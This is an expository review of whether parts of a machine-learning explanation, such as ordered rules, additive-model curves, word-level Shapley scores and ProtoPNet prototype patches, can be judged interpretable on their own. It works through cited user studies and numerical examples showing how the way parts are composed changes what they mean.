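# Whether parts of a machine explanation can be judged interpretable apart from the whole

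## What counts as a part of an explanation, and what it means to judge one

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using numbers fitted to data, and people usually cannot tell from those numbers why a given input produced a given output. Interpretability research tries to provide explanations, meaning accounts of how the model works that a person can read. An explanation may be a list of if-then rules, a set of curves showing how predicted risk changes with age or blood pressure, a handful of image patches (as in prototype networks, which classify a picture by matching pieces of it to pieces of training pictures), or a few paragraphs of written reasoning. Most of these consist of smaller units, and researchers often test the units one at a time and then call the whole explanation interpretable. Whether that inference holds depends on the kind of explanation and on what they mean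 by "part" and "interpretable".

Suppose a lender's program decides on loans with three rules. An income above £30,000 earns two points, a missed payment in the past year loses three, and an account more than five years old earns two. Each rule is a *part*, a unit that a person can read on its own. The program adds the points and approves the loan if the total is above zero. This adding and comparing is the *composition*, the operation that combines the parts into the output. The *whole explanation* is all the parts used for a decision together with their composition. An applicant with a good income, an old account and one missed payment scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and gets the loan. A second lender uses the same three rules but reads them in order, missed payments first, and decides by the first one that applies. It rejects the same applicant because of the missed payment. Someone who had read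 only the rules, even if they understood each one, could not tell which lender would approve the loan.

In a part-level test, researchers show people one such rule, or score it, without the rest of the explanation. In a whole-level test, they give people the full explanation and have them use it, for example to predict whether a particular applicant will get the loan.

### Three questions inside one

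The question "is this part interpretable?" runs together three others:

- Can a person say what the part refers to? If so, the part is *understandable*.
- Does the model use it that way? An explanation that matches what the model computes is *faithful*.
- Can a person get from the parts to the decision?

Whether people can understand an explanation and whether it matches what the model computes are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, produces sentences about those moves. Anyone can understand the sentences, but they may have little to do with how the first model chose. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) gives an example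 of the reverse, a short linear formula whose inputs are embeddings, which are strings of numbers that another model computed to represent the data. The formula is exactly what the model computes, but nobody can say what its terms refer to.

People can misunderstand a decision even when each part of its explanation is understandable and faithful. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 experiment by Bell and colleagues in which users looked at a drawing of a tree and named the most important variable. They tended to pick the one in the first question, which is not necessarily right. Each question in the drawing was legible and accurately reflected the model, so the mistake came from how the users combined them.

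*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses "descriptive accuracy" for faithfulness, the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model has learned, and distinguishes it from the model's accuracy about the world. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into a weaker and a stronger form. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A set of rules could reproduce every output of a network without any single rule corresponding to anything inside it, so matching outputs is weak evidence for judging parts one by one.

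### Decomposability and simulatability

Lipton named two properties that people tend to treat as one. One is *simulatability*, which a model has if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, the person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters (its fitted numbers) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, though human capacity limits what could count as reasonable. He sees two versions of the property for decision trees, since the full tree may be enormous while the path that any one case takes through it is short.

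*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. A question in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between an input and the outcome. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs are not decomposable.

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, can be decomposable without being simulatable if it has thousands of plainly named inputs. A person could work through a model with five engineered inputs on paper, but if nobody can describe those inputs, the person still wouldn't know what any term meant. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that anyone who claims interpretability should say which kind they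 mean.

Lipton's definition of decomposability does not require that a person be able to understand each piece *without the others*, but later definitions do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts models by Lipton's terms, describes decomposable models as ones whose components people can analyse independently. Murdoch and colleagues define a related property, *modularity*, which a model has if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making independently. They add that modular models are harder to understand than sparse or simulatable ones. Independence is a considerable addition to Lipton's definition, and a part-level test relies on it.

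Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure both of Lipton's properties with an online survey about mathematical formulas, which drew 334 responses and 2,672 answers. For simulatability, respondents estimated a formula's output or picked the right graph. One question gave the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), set x₁ to 8 and x₂ to 6.28, and offered four possible results. For decomposability, respondents said how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval, for instance whether it stays bounded and always has a value. This does not quite test a part, since respondents need the entire formula to answer. The researchers pooled the two kinds of answer, assuming that both properties are equally good proxies for interpretability, so their fitted model cannot show whether success at one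 went with success at the other.

That model is informative about composition all the same. It predicts a score, the share of correct answers weighted by the respondents' confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations nested directly in one another)

With these weights, adding "+ x" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, while wrapping cos x in a sine lowers it by 8.6. The fit uses 73 data points and accounts for only about half the variation, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, in this survey, how the pieces were nested mattered much more than how many there were.

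### Cognitive chunks and three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks* and list properties of them that might affect how well an explanation serves people. The first is their form, which may be a raw input, a derived notion such as "neurological disorder", or a prototype. The second is their number, which interacts with form because a prototype can hold far more information than a single input. The third is the level of compositionality, or whether some structure organises the chunks. For example, an explanation might define a new unit out of raw ones and then use it, which limits what a reader has to process at one time. The fourth is whether the chunks combine linearly, monotonically (more of one always pushes the output the same way), or in a way people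 find less natural. The last is uncertainty and randomness, and how well people understand them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offered these factors as hypotheses to test experimentally. Form is a property of a single chunk, but number, compositionality and interactions are properties of the collection, so a test that shows one chunk at a time cannot measure them. Chunks also differ between readers. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases, while a layperson has to remember two separate items.

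The same paper sorts evaluations of interpretability into three kinds, by who takes part and what they do:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts the explanation in front of the people who would use it, on the real task or a close relative of it. Doctors make diagnoses with the system, and the researcher checks whether the explanations help them to catch errors or learn something new.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simplified tasks, often with lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find. People may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, right or wrong. In counterfactual simulation they say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
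- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree, stands in for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once human experiments have already validated the class of model in question.

Each kind of evaluation can be applied to parts of an explanation or to the whole. A participant can choose between two image patches or between two complete explanations, and a proxy measure can be the number of rules in a list or a score for a single rule. Forward simulation comes closest to Lipton's simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that a study's claim match its type of evaluation. They were referring to the three kinds, but the requirement applies equally when a claim about a whole explanation is based on tests of its parts.

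### The case for judging parts separately

In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) take from the philosopher Carl Hempel the observation that human explanations break into simple components, each addressing a few aspects of the evidence. A doctor might say that a fever rules out a cold and leaves bronchitis or pneumonia, and then that chills favour pneumonia. From this and related work, they derive the design principles that machine explanations should be modular, have components based on quantities people easily understand, and include only the most relevant facts.

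They put the principles into practice with the *weight of evidence*, an older statistical measure. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)], the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it, the fever has a weight of log 2 and doubles the odds of flu. Adding the weights to the log odds before any evidence gives the log odds after it. The parts are not fully separate, because each weight after the first takes the earlier evidence as given, so the order can change their values. If fever and chills nearly always occur together, with or without flu, whichever is counted first gets most of their combined weight, which is the same in either order.

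Modularity and brevity also conflict. When there are many possible diagnoses, the method rules out groups of them in steps, for example bacterial diseases before individual viral ones. Smaller steps are easier to follow, but the explanation needs more of them. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues add a penalty that steers the method towards halving the remaining possibilities at each step, so that 64 diagnoses take about six steps. They call this a sensible generic choice and say that the choice should ideally depend on the application and the user.

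Ten machine-learning practitioners tried the resulting tool on a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Using the step-by-step version, seven accurately answered questions about why the model had rejected particular categories. Participants kept switching between individual inputs and groups of inputs because they learned different things from each. The study was small, and only the step-by-step version could answer its questions precisely. It therefore shows that people can use explanations in pieces, but not that doing so helps them understand the whole better.

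A more practical argument is that large networks are too big to take in whole. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and nobody in that research proposes to do it all at once. Researchers break the network into components, study these in isolation, form hypotheses about what each does and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, they improve the breakdown or the description. Gauderis and colleagues defend the general strategy as divide and conquer, in which local understanding of the parts adds up to an account of the model's behaviour, provided the breakdown is good.

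Judging parts separately also helps people repair a model. Murdoch and colleagues retell the case of a model, fitted to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, that predicted the risk of death by adding separate terms for single inputs and pairs of inputs. Researchers who inspected the terms one at a time found that asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. The term was faithful to the model and matched the records, because patients with asthma had received aggressive care and survived more often. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients lower priority. Inspecting that term alone was enough to find the fault and see where to correct it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) aims to make repair similarly easy by isolating the parts of an image classifier, so that a person can edit one with a predictable effect.

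Sokol and Vogt ask whether interpretability is modular and answer that some models can remain interpretable however large they grow, "with certain caveats". The model must either process data hierarchically, as a tree does, or base its predictions on factors that people can handle independently, as in a model that adds one curve per input. Breaking an explanation into digestible pieces may also narrow its scope and remove context, leaving it truthful but partial. For example, a statement that a slightly higher income would have won the loan holds for one applicant, and only while everything else about that applicant stays the same. A transparent piece also does not help a reader who lacks the knowledge to interpret it. People hold roughly seven items in working memory, and they need repeated exposure to combine several pieces into one familiar chunk.

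### The case against

Combining parts may change what each one means. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A person can read the vaccination weight alone, and the model does use it, but its meaning depends on the other inputs. Combining parts may also obscure how each one contributes to the output. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, imagine a model in which one component computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. A person who understands both components still does not know whether the model adds the factors, multiplies them or includes an interaction between them. Factors of 3 and 4 could make 7, 12 or something else. They write that "composition itself requires explanation"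 and base a formal criterion on that requirement. For Gauderis and colleagues, the problem can start earlier, with the choice of parts. If researchers divide a model in the wrong places, their description of each piece may be correct and pass its checks, but the descriptions together will still not explain what the model does.

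## Rules, curves and word scores read one at a time

Rules, curves and single-word scores are simple enough that a reader can calculate what each part contributes to a decision and how much that contribution depends on the other parts. A reader can safely interpret a part alone only if it does not interact with the others. These explanations often contain some interaction, so it matters how much there is and whether readers notice it.

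### Ordered lists and rule sets

Take a lender whose program works down a list of rules and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the applicant is under 25, deny.
2. If the applicant's income is over £50,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, deny.

Someone who reads only the second rule will expect a 23-year-old with an income of £60,000 to get the loan. The program denies it, because it stops at the first rule. The second rule applies only to people of 25 or more. In general, if s₁, s₂ and so on are the conditions of the rules, rule k decides the cases for which

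sₖ and not sₖ₋₁ and … and not s₁

is true. The negations of all k − 1 earlier rules belong to its meaning, although none of them appears in its text.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, count these inherited conditions as part of a rule's length. Their example is a list that an algorithm learned from medical records. Its six rules contain ten conditions, an average of 1.7 each. With the inherited conditions included, the lengths are 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and the average is 6.7. As written, the third rule diagnoses diabetes in patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold, but it covers only those who are not at risk of depression and who do not combine a respiratory illness, smoking and an age of 50 or more. Diseases that first appear far down such a list are described mostly by the earlier rules that a patient does not meet.

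A rule in a list can be read alone if no earlier rule that gives a different output could apply to the same case. If the lender's first rule denied people under 18 and the second approved people over 60, their order wouldn't matter. Rules taken from a decision tree can also be read alone if each one states every condition on its path. Sokol and Vogt suggest extracting rules this way to make a tree readable again when it has grown too large.

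Lakkaraju and colleagues prefer unordered *rule sets*, which they call decision sets. Each rule applies to any case that fits it, whatever the other rules are, so it has to be accurate by itself. Difficulties arise when no rule fits a case or several do. In the rule set they print beside the list, one rule diagnoses lung cancer in smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another diagnoses diabetes in smokers of 60 or over with a body mass index above a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker can easily fit both.

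The method needs a default class for cases that no rule fits, which in the experiments was the most common class in the training data. When several rules fit, the method uses the one with the highest F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right when it applies with how many cases of its class it correctly identifies. Across the datasets on medical diagnosis, school dropout and bail, the program had to use the default or this tie-break for 14% to 22% of cases.

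With this tie-break, a rule set gives exactly the same outputs as a list ordered from the highest F1 score to the lowest, but the reader does not see the order. The rules are more readable because the training procedure penalises overlap, so the hidden order seldom matters. *No silver bullet*, which argues that even supposedly interpretable models need explaining, points out that a set whose overlapping rules predict different classes is not a classification function, since it gives one case two answers. It also objects that Lakkaraju and colleagues measure overlap only on the cases in their dataset. Two rules that never apply to the same patient in the training records may both apply to a new patient.

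On the medical data, the penalty on overlap barely affected how well the model separated the classes, but the preference for few and short rules reduced that separation somewhat. Lakkaraju and colleagues scored each model on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their full method scored 61.2. Without the overlap penalty it scored 61.0, and without the preference for few and short rules it scored 63.6.

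They also ran a user study with 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a rule set or an ordered list and answered twelve questions about it. For ten of the questions, students read a few facts about an imaginary patient and judged whether these were enough to be sure of a particular diagnosis. For the other two, they wrote a short paragraph describing all the patients to whom the model would assign a given disease. Two people graded each paragraph independently, and the researchers dropped the ones on which the graders disagreed.

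Students who had the rule set wrote accurate descriptions 81% of the time, compared with 17% for those who had the list. A correct description took 113 seconds and 31 words on average with the set, and 397 seconds and 121 words with the list. The gap was smaller on the short questions, which students answered correctly 97% of the time with the set and 82% with the list, taking 28 and 36 seconds per question.

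The students' mistakes explain the gap. They tended to describe both kinds of model as a collection of unconnected conditions, which is correct for a rule set but wrong for a list. With lists, they often left out the negations that come from earlier rules. With rule sets, their errors were mostly omissions, such as describing one rule when several led to the same disease. They read each rule as if it stood alone even though they knew how if-then-else statements work.

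The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The set and the list were different models, learned from the same data by different algorithms, and the list had no rule for two of the rarer diseases. The questions also suited rule sets. To describe everyone with depression, a reader of a list has to work out the negations for each depression rule. Diagnosing one patient whose details are all known is easier, because the reader only has to start at the top and stop at the first match. The study did not test this second task, in which a list should do best.

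### Length, repetition and new concepts

People may understand every rule in a set and still take a long time to use them together. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured this with rule sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use outside knowledge. Participants saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed the practice questions and did not stall. They varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each output, how often the relevant inputs recurred, and how many new concepts the rules introduced.

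Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to the time taken to answer correctly, depending on whether the subject was food or medicine. Each repetition of the relevant inputs added 2.1 to 2.4 seconds, and each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Accuracy changed little.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, repeated the experiments with 900 recruits and added two tasks, forward simulation and a counterfactual question about whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct. A new concept again added the most time, about 6 seconds. An extra line added only about 1 second, and the effect of repetition was indistinguishable from zero. Going by the published p-values, the effect of extra lines was significant only in the medical version after correction for the number of tests, although the article's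 text refers to the food version. In the experiment on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, and participants got more of them wrong. So people who can apply a set of rules may still struggle to say what would change the result.

The finding about new concepts is the most relevant to reading parts alone. A rule set can define a concept in one line, for example "if the alien is coughing or checking the news, it is windy", and then use "windy" in later rules, or it can write out "coughing or checking the news" each time. Participants were faster when the rules spelled everything out, by 12 to 15 seconds in the study by Narayanan and colleagues and by 8 to 13 seconds in the later one. Both teams had expected named concepts to save time. A rule that mentions "windy" is shorter, but the reader has to find another line to learn what it means.

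This may not hold for concepts that people already know or that recur often. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, the researchers explain that each named concept appeared only twice after its definition and that participants needed every concept to reach the answer. An arbitrary name used twice saves little reading, whereas a doctor who sees "diabetic" in a rule already knows what it means.

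Because repetition had a weak effect, Lage and colleagues suggest that designers worry less about keeping rules distinct and more about length and new concepts. But rules can repeat a term without overlapping. If two rules both mention smoking but never apply to the same patient, the repetition only adds a little scanning time. The experiments provide little evidence about the conflicts that make a tie-break necessary.

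Both studies also removed many people who could not do the task. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions. No set had more than ten rules, not counting definitions. Among the remaining participants, no form of added complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They were told to put accuracy before speed, so the added complexity probably slowed them down instead. The results show that people who can handle formal rules can use a short set correctly if they have time, but they cannot show how long a set can get before people no longer use it correctly.

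Some developers summarise the rules instead of showing them. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, on communicating the risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer, turns the rules that apply to a patient into a chart or a list of weighted factors. The paper analyses the weights numerically and uses a separate user study to compare the two displays with the raw rules. Participants see the weights, the grouping of factors and the graphics together, so a preference for the chart would be evidence about the complete explanation but would not show that the individual weights are right.

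### Curves and the interactions between them

An additive model calculates one number for each input and adds them up. The function that turns an input into its number can have any shape, and developers usually draw it as a curve, for example of risk against age. Many such models also include *interactions*, terms that depend on two inputs together:

prediction = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

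Here c is a constant, f₁ and f₂ are the curves, and f₁₂ is an interaction. If the model has no interactions and the inputs can vary independently, each curve has a fixed shape and an exact meaning. If the age curve rises by 3 between 50 and 60, that change in age adds 3 to the prediction for everybody. With interactions, the shape of a curve is partly a matter of choice.

Suppose a model warns about two drugs that are dangerous only in combination. Let x₁ be 1 if a patient takes drug A and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be the same for drug B. The model's prediction is x₁ · x₂, which is 1 for patients who take both drugs and 0 for everyone else. Half of the patients take each drug, independently of the other.

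The simplest description of this model puts everything in the interaction. The constant is 0, both curves are flat at 0, and f₁₂ is x₁ · x₂. A person who looks at the curve for drug A will conclude that drug A makes no difference. Another description of the same model has a constant of 0.25 and gives each part a value in every case:

| Drug A | Drug B | Constant | Curve for A | Curve for B | Interaction | Prediction |
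|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The predictions are identical, but the curve for drug A now rises by 0.5. If f₁ is instead −x₁ and f₁₂ is x₁ · x₂ + x₁, the curve for drug A falls by 1, and the sum is still x₁ · x₂. No test of the model's outputs can distinguish these descriptions, and all of them are faithful in that their parts add up to what the model computes.

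To settle on one description, Lengerich and colleagues (2020) use the functional ANOVA, a standard way of splitting a function into an average, effects of single inputs and interactions. Their procedure, which they call *purification*, requires every curve to average zero over the data and every interaction to average zero over either input while the other stays fixed. Anything a simpler term could express must then go into that term.

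For the two drugs, purification starts with the interaction x₁ · x₂ and flat curves. The interaction averages 0.5 among patients who take drug A, because half of them also take B, and 0 among the others. Moving these averages into the curve for A leaves an interaction of +0.5 for patients who take both drugs, −0.5 for those who take only A, and 0 for the rest. The interaction now averages +0.25 among patients who take B and −0.25 among those who don't, and these averages move into the curve for B. The remaining interaction is +0.25 or −0.25, as in the table. The curve for A is now 0 for patients who don't take A and 0.5 for those who do. Its average of 0.25 moves into the constant, which leaves the curve at −0.25 and +0.25.

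Purification makes the curve unique only for a given population. If 90% of patients took drug B, the curve for drug A would rise by 0.9, and if 10% took it, by 0.1. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model, with the same output for any given patient, and get different curves for the same drug. The calculation is also less intuitive when inputs are related. Suppose that half of the patients still take each drug, but 80% take either both or neither. The purified curve for A rises by 0.5 as before, but the average prediction is 0.8 higher for patients who take A than for those who don't. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the curve can't tell which one it shows.

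The purified curve does not describe any individual patient either. It shows a rise of 0.5 from taking drug A, but the prediction changes by 0 for patients who do not take B and by 1 for those who do. Sokol and Vogt mention a plot that avoids this, the *individual conditional expectation*, which shows how the output changes for one case as one input varies. For the two drugs, it would give a flat line for some patients and a steep one for others. This keeps the interaction visible but replaces one curve with many lines.

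In the pneumonia model, the asthma term alone was enough to reveal a serious fault. But to know how much asthma changed a particular patient's prediction, a doctor would also have needed every pair term that included asthma.

A model without any interactions can still mislead people about what its parts mean. A simple calculation shows how the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example can change sign. Imagine 1,000 old people, of whom 800 are vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, of whom 200 are. Vaccination lowers the risk of flu by 4 percentage points in both groups, from 24% to 20% among the old and from 6% to 2% among the young. A linear model with inputs for age and vaccination fits these figures exactly:

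risk = 6 + 18 × (old) − 4 × (vaccinated)

Now remove age from the inputs. Of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 164 catch flu (160 old and 4 young), and of the 1,000 unvaccinated, 96 do (48 in each group). The best linear model becomes

risk = 9.6 + 6.8 × (vaccinated)

and vaccination appears to raise the risk. Most vaccinated people in this population are old, so the weight on vaccination absorbs part of the effect of age.

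Unlike the two descriptions of the drug model, these are different models with different predictions, and each weight is correct for its own model. Purification would not help, because there is no interaction to move. The weight of −4 comes from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age, and the weight of +6.8 comes from comparing all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated ones. A reader has to know the full list of inputs to tell which comparison a weight represents, and even then may not know whether the list leaves out something important, such as an immune deficiency.

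### Scores for words, word pairs and spans

A common way to explain a text classifier's output is to score each word by how much it contributed. One such score is the *Shapley value*, the average change in the output when the word is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding the words. Shapley values have the same difficulty with interactions as the curves do.

Suppose a model compares "A man playing guitar on stage" with "A man playing banjo on the floor" and outputs 1 for a contradiction only if both "guitar" and "banjo" are present. Adding "guitar" first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. "Banjo" gets the same value. A model that added 0.5 for each word would produce the same scores, yet deleting "guitar" would lower the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to 0.5. Although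 the scores are exact, they do not show that the contradiction lies in the relation between the two words.

Researchers have therefore extended these methods to pairs of words, one from each text, and to pairs of *spans*, runs of neighbouring words such as "on stage" and "on the floor". In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared scores for single words, word pairs and span pairs. They used two tasks that depend on relations between texts. In one, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in the other it checks a claim against evidence. They tested two language models, BERT and BART, both small by present standards. They calculated the scores from Shapley values, from the models' attention weights, and from gradients, which measure how sensitive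 the output is to each word, giving twelve combinations of task, model and method.

A pair score under their Shapley definition does distinguish the two imaginary models. The pair "guitar" and "banjo" scores 0.5 in the model where both words are necessary and 0.25 in the model where each word adds half. But the second model has no interaction between the words, so a positive pair score does not by itself mean that the words interact.

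Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking words. To test *comprehensiveness*, they removed the highest-scoring words and checked whether the output changed, as it should if the explanation includes everything that matters. To test *sufficiency*, they kept only those words and checked whether the output stayed the same. They removed or kept the same number of words for each type of explanation, because spans would otherwise have had an advantage.

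Single words were the most comprehensive in seven of the twelve combinations and word pairs in the other five. Spans never came first, because they tend to include neighbouring words that make the phrase readable but do not affect the output. Spans were the most sufficient in seven combinations and single words in three. But only single words consistently did better than randomly chosen words on this test. Pairs and spans often failed to do so in fact-checking, where the texts are longer. Joining words into phrases therefore made the explanations easier to read but less faithful in some respects.

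Sun and colleagues measured simulatability by training a second network to predict the first one's outputs from text with the explanation marked, then comparing it with a network trained without explanations. Spans usually helped most, improving the predictions by 1.8 to 7.9 points on a 100-point scale. Single words improved them by 0.7 to 8.3 points and word pairs by 0.6 to 5.5. The researchers did not test people, relying instead on earlier work in which results from trained networks correlated with human ones. But a network can learn regularities in the marks that a person would never notice, so human readers may not see the same gains.

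Their measure of complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few pieces have most of the importance. Two pieces with equal scores give 0.69, and two that split the importance 90 to 10 give 0.33. Spans and single words did about equally well on this measure, and word pairs generally did worse. The measure indicates how clearly the important pieces stand out but not how hard each one is to understand, because it counts a pair of six-word spans as one unit, the same as a single word.

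The comparison with human annotation most clearly separates the parts of an explanation from how they are joined. Annotators had marked which words or spans in the two texts they considered related, and Sun and colleagues scored the explanations against these marks. One score counted only whether an explanation contained the right words, and the other required it to join the right words to each other. On the first score, word pairs and spans mostly did better than single words, which scored below a random selection in ten of the twelve combinations. The comparison was not entirely even, because for fact-checking the standard for single words came from annotations of pairs.

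Two explanations scored barely better than chance for containing the right words, but one connected those words far better than chance and the other far worse. In fact-checking with BERT, word pairs from the Shapley method scored 66.9 out of 100 for containing the right words, and random pairs scored 65.9. For connecting the words correctly, the Shapley pairs scored 4.0 and random pairs scored 10.2. On the sentence task, spans based on BERT's attention weights scored 78.3 for words, compared with 77.0 for random spans, and 57.4 for connections, compared with 33.8.

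## How a prototype network explains a classification

Most of the inputs in the last section had names, such as age or "guitar". An image classifier starts from pixels, and nobody can say what the brightness of a single pixel means for a decision. Prototype networks use a larger unit, a patch of a photograph. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which most later designs modify. They liken its method to a radiologist comparing a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

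Their main test used CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species often used in this research. They cropped each photograph to the bird and trained the network with only species labels. Heads and wings weren't marked, so the network had to find useful patches itself.

### From a photograph to a total for each species

A trained ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional network, a common type of image-processing network, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Each position holds a vector, here a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and corresponds to a region of the photograph.
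2. The network compares each of these 49 vectors with each of its stored prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. There are ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all.
3. It converts the distance d between two vectors into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the score finite when d is zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
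5. A final layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up, separately for each species. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The species with the highest total wins.

The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 0.1 at a squared distance of 10, 0.7 at 1, 2.4 at 0.1, 4.6 at 0.01, and 9.2 for a perfect match. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

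The score never reaches zero, however large the distance. A prototype of a red throat therefore gets a score even on a bird without a red throat, from whichever patch is closest. Because the network keeps only one score per prototype, the final layer has no information about where a match occurred or how many there were. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's open problems, lists among the limits of such networks that they can't count how often a prototype occurs or represent how several prototypes relate to one another.

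### Replacing prototypes with training patches

The first stage of training adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together to classify the training photographs correctly, with two added penalties. One is high when a photograph has no patch close to any prototype of its own species, and the other is high when it has a patch close to a prototype of a different species.

At this point, a prototype is a list of numbers that helps with classification. It may not correspond to any patch of any photograph, so there is nothing to show a person. ProtoPNet therefore searches all the training photographs of the same species for the patch whose vector is nearest to the prototype, and replaces the prototype with that vector. To display the result, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the training photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains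 the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

The claim that ProtoPNet is interpretable rests on this replacement, which makes the prototype exactly the vector that the network computes for the displayed patch. Without it, the patch would only be the nearest available illustration of the numbers that the network uses. Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's developers, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this exact match makes the explanation real rather than constructed afterwards, because the similarities it displays determine the predicted class. But the match is between vectors, while a person sees a rectangle of pixels. Sacha, Jura and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) that pixels outside the rectangle can also affect the vector.

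Moving the prototypes can change the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct classification survives if, among other conditions, the prototypes move only slightly, the weights for other species' prototypes are zero, and the winning total leads the next by at least

2m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. With ten prototypes per species, the lead has to be more than 13.8 whatever δ is. For comparison, the best match Chen and colleagues describe in their walkthrough of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499. Many decisions with smaller leads may also survive the replacement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

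The last stage of training adjusts the final weights while the prototypes stay fixed. A penalty pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning of the form "this is species X because it does not look like species Y". The weights that started at 1 can also change, so a reader needs those too to reproduce a total.

The finished networks correctly identified 76.1% to 80.2% of the cropped birds, depending on the convolutional network used. Their accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same convolutional network without prototypes.

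### A larger total without a closer match

Suppose that a network distinguishes two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each. On a new image, A's prototypes score 2.0 and 0.5, and B's score 1.9 and 0.9. With the starting weights, the totals are:

| Class | Own prototypes | Other class's prototypes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | −0.5 × 2.8 = −1.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 | −0.5 × 2.5 = −1.25 | 1.55 |

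The network chooses B, although the best single match belongs to A. Someone who saw only that match would expect the network to choose A, however well they understood the match.

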